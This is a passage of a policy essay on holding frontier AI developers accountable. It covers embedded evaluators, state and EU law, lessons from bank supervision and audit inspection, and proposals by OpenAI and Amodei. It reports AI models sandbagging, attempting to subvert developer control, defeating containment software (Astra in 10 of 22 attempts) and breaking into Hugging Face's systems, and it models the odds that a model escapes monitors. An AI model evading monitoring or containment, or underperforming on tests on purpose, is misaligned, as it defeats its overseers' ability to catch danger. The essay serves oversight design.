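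During that work, Anthropic agreed to give a METR team lasting access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the evaluators would have employee-like access and publish their own risk assessments. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR can comment publicly on whether the removals were justified.

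Anthropic had broader powers over the assessment of its research pace, where it could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence removed, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it.

The House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked about these redactions in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has a real reason not to publish methods that accelerate AI research, since doing so could increase the danger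 that METR was assessing. That reason is weaker when the disclosure is confidential and made to a legislature or regulator.

Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

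The complaint about staffing is partly fair, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks is only about half a year's work for one person. METR also acknowledged, after an earlier review of an Anthropic report, that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The complaint about authority seems the most serious. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing criticism or by revealing that it has lost access, but it can't order the company to do anything. Still, METR publicly disputed one of Anthropic's verdicts, so it was not merely endorsing what it was shown.

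OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments, which give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

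The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the agreements at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain the OpenAI agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
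|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
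| What the evaluator can disclose about this | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because a model can do harm before its release, as the one that broke into Hugging Face's systems did. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could not tell the public, but the board's Safety and Security Committee would receive its full findings and have to decide whether to act.

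Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks by individual employees, but it lets the company block publication of an accurate remark that Apollo cannot prove another way.

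NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that the evaluators had narrow assignments and could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this work, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Transluce also says its access is not "employee-level", but it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

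Goodfire, by contrast, will study the internals of OpenAI's models mainly to help the company's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. This may improve safety, but a consultant who helps build the safeguards is poorly placed to judge them. Audit firms faced the same conflict of interest when they sold consulting to the companies they audited.

Apollo will test four claims instead of asking whether a model is safe overall, and dividing up OpenAI's judgment this way may be most useful for accountability. One of the claims is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single clear transcript could disprove it, so an outsider can do more than offer a rival opinion, even though no capability threshold is involved. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little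 if its findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

Companies can also accept review as a group. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the text of the models' reasoning. METR gave each company a private report, and the public report could include a company's non-public facts only with that company's approval. A joint review makes it easier to compare companies, and a company that stayed out would have to explain why.

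### What the law enforces

California's Senate Bill 53 makes a developer's published framework legally binding, but the developer still writes it. If a company promises to stop if a model reaches a stated score and then continues, the state's attorney general can allege a breach by comparing the promise with the score. If the company promises a holistic judgment, the attorney general may have to show that the company never made one or did not follow its own procedure.

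The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake of judgment is therefore fairly safe. Records of internal disagreement matter under this exception because they might show that a company did not believe what it published. These records may reach the authorities, since the law protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers or violations.

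The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold at which the heaviest duties begin, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Companies may fear a public finding that they broke their word more than they fear the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have rejected the developer's own judgment of that risk. The changes agreed with the governor replaced that prohibition with duties closer to California's.

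A developer can also keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the law enforces. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. The governance framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at the Critical level. It does refer readers to the Preparedness Framework for details, so a lawyer might argue that the law covers parts of that policy too. Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses legal requirements in separate documents.

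Separate documents have a legitimate purpose because the laws and the voluntary policies cover different harms. OpenAI's governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers only much larger harms. But if an outsider catches a company breaking a voluntary promise, there may be no regulator that can enforce it directly.

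The European Union's Code of Practice gives outsiders somewhat more power. Signatories choose their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk, but must explain their reasoning in a report to the European Commission. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless they can't find any or the model is similar in safety to one already assessed. The Code is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, but the Act itself requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission can challenge the substance of a judgment as well as the procedure.

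### What bank supervision shows

Anthropic has compared METR's embedded staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have much stronger powers, because they can legally demand records and their agencies can issue binding orders. American regulators have used both bright-line triggers and judgment, and each has failed in ways relevant to AI safety frameworks.

In the 1980s, American regulators let many failing savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of triggers based on a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses. The law requires stricter responses as that capital shrinks. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally close it or take control within 90 days.

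The triggers limited regulators' freedom to delay, but they relied on a number that changed too late. Suppose a bank reports assets of $1 billion and equity of $20 million, exactly 2% of assets. If its loans are worth $30 million less than its books show, its debts already exceed its assets by $10 million. Bankers have some discretion over when to recognise such losses and a strong reason to wait.

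*Bank Regulation* (US Government Accountability Office, 2011) examined how the triggers worked during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action because of low capital and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through it. The comparison leaves out banks that recovered because a trigger made them raise capital, so it does not show that the triggers were useless. But the triggers did not prevent widespread losses, though preventing them was one of their main purposes.

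The same review found that examiners had often noticed problems well before a bank failed, but their agencies' enforcement was inconsistent and sometimes late. The review recommended that regulators consider improving the framework, for example by adding triggers based on other signs of trouble. More signals would have helped only if they had also made regulators act sooner.

Examiners can have both the warning signals and the discretion to act and still do too little, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Its official capital ratios were still well above the minimum, partly because they left out large losses on its bonds, so the capital triggers had not required anyone to act. In its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve found that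 its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and that when they did identify problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors were planning to lower its rating for interest-rate risk but had not finished. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, so it may have had reason to blame an earlier change of policy, but it released many of the underlying documents with the review.

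Giving embedded evaluators more access would not prevent this kind of failure. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank could see a great deal and had legal powers that METR lacks, yet warnings accumulated with no deadline for acting on them. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to an open supervisory finding is an evaluator's objection that the company has neither answered nor resolved. A framework could require the company to publish the number and age of these objections without revealing confidential details.

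### What inspectors find in audits

Auditing has a way to check people's judgment without repeating all their work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and ask whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. They mainly check the process, because an auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be correct.

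The board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones. Even so, they show that licensed professionals who expect inspections, and whom investors can sue, often fail to justify their judgments properly. Safety teams at AI developers work under newer standards and much less scrutiny, so their files are unlikely to be better.

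Inspection probably improves audits as well as exposing bad ones. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that did not. Auditors subject to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of earnings management. These results support the claim but don't prove it, because countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways.

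The board's rules on publication also give firms a reason to fix what inspectors find. The board publishes failures in individual audits without naming the clients. By law, it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors likewise allow time for fixes before publication. But under the audit rules, the inspectors decide whether the fix is good enough, and they can publish the criticism without the firm's consent.

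## How can a trigger and a judgment be combined?

The 12-month rule for audit firms combines a trigger with a judgment, since the law sets the deadline and inspectors judge whether a firm has corrected its faults. Safety frameworks can also set some steps in advance and leave others to experts, depending on which failure the drafters fear most.

### Designs and the failures they guard against

If drafters fear that nobody will look closely at a dangerous model, they can use a low trigger to force a review. Alert thresholds work this way, as does NEWS2's rule that one extreme value brings a doctor to the patient. In the earlier example of a 100-question test, a cut-off of 40 missed the more capable model only 0.6% of the time but flagged the safer one 54% of the time. Suppose experts review every flagged model, and wrongly clear 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly judge 15% of the safe ones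 to be dangerous. If their errors are independent of the test's, the two steps together miss 1 − 0.994 × 0.80, or about 20%, of dangerous models and give false alarms for 0.54 × 0.15, or about 8%, of safe ones. With the trigger, experts review nearly all the dangerous models and only about half the safe ones, but it can't correct the mistakes they make in those reviews.

Drafters who fear that experts will find reasons to drop a safeguard can let the panel raise the safeguard level but not lower it. The experts then can't overrule a high score, but they can still ask for more safeguards after a low one. OpenAI's board committee has a similar one-way power, since it can stop a release that the company's thresholds would permit. The drawback is that the developer must act on a high score even if the test is faulty, until somebody changes the rule. A developer that can never dismiss a bad score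 also has more reason to test less rigorously, so this design needs outside checks on elicitation.

Experts often can't decide whether a model is dangerous, and a framework has to specify what happens then. Suppose that of 100 dangerous models, reviewers identify 50, wrongly clear 20 and can't decide about 30. Of 100 safe models, they clear 60, wrongly judge 15 dangerous and can't decide about 25.

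| If the reviewers can't decide | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The present safeguards stay | 50% | 15% |
| Stronger safeguards apply | 20% | 40% |

A developer that requires stronger safeguards unless a rule-out case succeeds, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, moves from the first row to the second. Its reviewers are no better at recognising danger, but their doubts now lead to stronger safeguards. If those safeguards are very expensive, the pressure Karnofsky described may also lead reviewers to treat unclear cases as clear.

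Recording the indicators and weights in a document before testing prevents the developer from choosing its evidence afterwards. The document should also specify the number of runs, how much effort to spend on elicitation and what to do if a test breaks. A developer that wants to keep its tests secret could deposit the document with an outside evaluator, who would later compare it with the verdict.

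A formula fixed in advance will sometimes leave out a decisive fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The framework can let experts depart from the formula if they publish its result, their own judgment and the fact that justifies the difference. There are so few frontier models that outsiders may need years to tell whether a company's departures mostly favour its products. They can test a single reason sooner by checking whether it applied equally to an earlier model but the company didn't use it then.

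### What a second check adds

Suppose that a trigger misses 31% of dangerous models and a panel of experts misses 20%. The trigger gives a false alarm for 10% of safe models and the panel for 15%. If either can require stronger safeguards, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent:

misses = 0.31 × 0.20 = 6.2%

false alarms = 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 23.5%

| Stronger safeguards are due if | Miss | False alarm |
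|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | 31% | 10% |
| The panel finds danger | 20% | 15% |
| Either happens | 6.2% | 23.5% |
| Both happen | 44.8% | 1.5% |

Shared causes of error make the gain smaller. Suppose sandbagging or weak elicitation hides 10 of every 100 dangerous models from both checks, while each check's overall miss rate stays the same. Of the other 90 models, the trigger misses 21 and the panel misses 10. If those errors are independent, both checks miss 90 × (21/90) × (10/90), or about 2.3, of the 90. The combined miss rate is then about 12.3%, twice the original figure.

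| Dangerous models hidden from both checks by a shared cause | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2% |
| 5% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 12.3% |
| 15% | 15.9% |
| 20% | 20% |

In the last row, every model that gets past the panel also gets past the trigger, so the trigger catches nothing extra but may still add false alarms. If its false alarms are still independent of the panel's, the combination has the same 20% miss rate as the panel alone but a higher false-alarm rate, 23.5% instead of 15%.

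A panel that mostly rereads the scores the trigger uses will add little. Its members should also study other kinds of evidence, and write down their judgment before they learn whether the trigger fired.

Suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous. Among 1,000 models, adding the trigger to the panel prevents about 14 misses and causes about 77 more false alarms, or 5.5 for each miss prevented. If a shared cause hides 10% of dangerous models, the ratio rises to about ten to one. Both ratios seem acceptable if a miss could mean a catastrophe and a false alarm means a few weeks' delay.

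However, a false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers, while a miss mostly harms the public. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore accept too few false alarms. A regulator may accept too many if people blame it for disasters but not for delays.

A framework can reduce this conflict by combining the two checks differently for different responses. Either check could be enough to require closer monitoring, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse, while an automatic halt might require both. Common rules across companies would also help, because a developer that pauses alone over a false alarm may lose customers to its rivals, but it loses fewer if the same test stops them too.

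### Safety cases

A framework can require the developer to argue that its system is safe, whether or not the indicators show danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries made such arguments long before AI developers did.

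*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It counts training as part of development, so a developer could have to make a safety case before a training run, when there is no finished model to test.

A safety case can succeed where a rule-out case fails, because the developer can concede that the model has a dangerous capability and argue that the safeguards contain it. Safety cases are therefore more useful once models pass every capability test.

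Suppose a developer argues that a training run is safe because the model is unlikely to try to escape, monitors would probably catch an attempt, and the isolated computing environment would probably contain it anyway. Suppose also that the chance of an attempt is 5%, the monitors miss 20% of attempts, and the environment fails in 10%. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.1%. If the environment fails only when the monitors also fail, the chance is 0.5%, five times as high.

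Reviewers can challenge each claim separately. For instance, OpenAI tested Astra against the kind of software that contains models inside the company, and the model defeated it in 10 of 22 attempts. A safety case that relied on similar software would have to explain why the real environment was stronger.

The main objection is that safety cases also rest on judgment. Someone has to decide which dangers to cover, whether a figure such as 5% is believable, and how much remaining risk is acceptable. The writers also know which conclusion they need, and may look harder for support than for flaws. Putting the burden of proof on the developer achieves little if the developer also decides whether it has met that burden, an objection Mowshowitz raised about Anthropic's "strong argument".

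A trigger can limit this freedom by fixing when a new safety case is due, and an outside reviewer with the power to reject that case can limit it further. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that outside bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It objects that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework never defines the safeguards that would meet its Critical standard.

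The post also suggests a bright line, which is to halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The two-month figure is based on roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The post describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary and treats having a concrete commitment as more important. Measuring a time horizon that long would be difficult because evaluators would need many tasks that take people months.

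### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a combination of this kind for the whole industry. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens:

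log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability that the model gave to each actual token)

Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, because e^0.69 is about 2. Researchers also call this quantity loss.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, does not know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Pachocki therefore argues that developers should agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. They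 should also agree on how to test the safety cases for such models by the time anyone first uses them.

Perplexity is a general measure, so using it as a trigger could force a review before anyone knows which new danger to look for, while a biology test covers only the threat its designers had in mind. Perplexity also comes from the probabilities a model gives to text before the training that turns it into an assistant, so it would probably be harder for a model to sandbag. If so, perplexity would fail for different reasons from most capability tests. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several.

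Perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models predict the same 1,000 words with a total loss of 1,000. One divides the text into 1,250 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.80, while the other uses 1,600 tokens, so its loss per token is about 0.63. Only the second would fall below a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but developers would still need a shared test text that none of their models had seen in training.

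Other objections are harder to answer. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) argues that success at predicting text does not correspond neatly to autonomy, misuse of tools or real-world risk, and would rather test what a model does in isolated environments. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable while staying above a loss limit, and OpenAI's "other measurements" would have to detect this.

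On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned the idea into two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the limits can move as confidence in safety techniques increases and human capabilities grow.

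This proposal would use a fixed line to decide when developers must stop and judgment to decide when they may continue. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI specified neither the cut-off nor the evidence needed to pass (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had found a similar gap in an earlier OpenAI plan, which described the federal override of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on.

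In a commentary, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair to the current text, because no developer could break the rule as written. But a limit that moves can still bind a company if someone outside the company decides when to move it. The proposal would be much stronger if it named that person or body.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

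On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable but wants companies to slow down enough to proceed safely. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole frontier.

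The risk assessments have the simplest trigger. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would have to do one every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Neither event depends on an evaluation score, so weak elicitation or sandbagging could not prevent the assessment. The company would still have to use judgment to reach its conclusions.

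Amodei would give the strongest power to the government, which could block a release, internal use or a training run if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". That word is a standard, and Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The developer would no longer make the final decision about its own model, as it does under a voluntary framework. The process would probably also need deadlines for acting on a warning, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had strong legal powers but were slow to use them.

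The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research for about 12% of the cycle, and the proposed legal wait would keep it out for 50% to 75%. The company could still use older models during the wait.

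Amodei argues that even the short wait prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next, and Reece agrees that it would help. The number of days is easy to check, but people would have to judge which models are "significantly" more capable. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its own wait, so someone must also decide which research counts as improving capabilities. For example, a tool that makes experiments run faster could serve both safety and capabilities research.

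For the last element, Parekh describes capability thresholds beyond which models could not be trained or deployed unless safety and security improved to match. This resembles the original if-then commitment, but it would be a legal requirement instead of a company's own promise.

| Proposal | What a line would settle | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's common limits | When developers must stop, using perplexity and other tests | Whether they can monitor the models well enough to continue, and when to move the limits |
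| Amodei's risk assessments | When an assessment is due | How large the risk is |
| Amodei's testing and blocking power | Nothing about the verdict | Whether the risk is unacceptable |
| Amodei's speed limit | How long the company must wait | Which models and research the wait covers |
| Amodei's pacing of the frontier | Which level of capability calls for more safety | Whether safety and security have kept up |

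Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. Such liability would discourage the behaviour accountants saw with the old lease tests, because a score just below a threshold would not protect a company that had reason to know its model was dangerous. Keeping this liability alongside the law combines a rule officials can enforce beforehand with a standard a court can apply afterwards. But the court can act only after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

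The outline may never become law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any such bill, while the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate. Until a law passes, Anthropic's own measures depend on its goodwill, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

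Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Amodei asserts without argument that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. OpenAI's proposal also assumes that developers will eventually be able to show that their safeguards are sufficient. If no known safeguard is good enough for a much more capable model, an honest reviewer would have to keep refusing permission, perhaps for years, while the companies and governments that wanted the model pressed for approval.
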